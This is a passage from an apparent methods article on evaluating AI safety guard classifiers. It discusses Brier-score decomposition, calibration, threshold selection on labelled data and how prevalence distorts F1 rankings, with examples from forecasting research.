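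Resolution is therefore between 0.14 and 0.25, and miscalibration between 0.35 and 0.46. Perfect recalibration would lower the Brier score on this dataset from 0.464 to 0.11 or less. An evaluator who saw only the Brier score might reject a guard that detects these attacks well.

Messoudi and Mansar also tested what happens when an operator trusts scores as they are. If the operator wants at most 10% of the passed items to be harmful, passing only items scored below 0.10 would guarantee that if the scores were calibrated. Across six datasets, two of them about document search, this rule exceeded its limit in about half of the cases. Choosing the threshold by a statistical test on labelled data reduced the failure rate to 7.8%.

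These tests used limits from 5% to 50%, which are loose for a safety operator. For a limit of 1%, the same test would need at least 230 labelled items below the threshold, none of them harmful.

### What testers report

Evaluators still feature single-threshold measures most prominently. A comparison of guards by Artificial Analysis, made in partnership with NVIDIA, leads with average F1 on three open datasets. It then gives response time, the share of unsafe content caught and the share of safe content allowed. The two shares are more useful than F1 because an operator can combine them with its own prevalence and cost ratio.

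F1 changes with prevalence. On Hu's balanced items, Qwen2.5-32B has an F1 of 0.87 for detecting harm and gpt-4.1-mini has 0.83. With the same error rates at 1% prevalence, their F1 scores would be 0.09 and 0.20, so gpt-4.1-mini would rank higher.

The closest published examples of a full decomposition in AI research come from tests of forecasting. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports all three Murphy terms for a language model's predictions on betting markets. *Foresight Arena* (2026) splits an agent's advantage over the market price into a gain in resolution and a reduction in miscalibration. The language-model agents had low miscalibration and resolution close to or above the market's.

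A safety team comparing two guard models could also use the test in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* to check whether a difference between them could be due to chance. The test compares two forecasters event by event and resamples the events. Comparing them on the same events removes the variation caused by some events being harder to predict than others.

The closest published work on cost-weighted proper scores is by Flores and colleagues, whose examples are medical. Hu released every model's score for every item, along with the labels, so anyone could use that data to produce a first safety example. They could calculate the decomposition's three terms under any cost weights and recompute them for a realistic prevalence.
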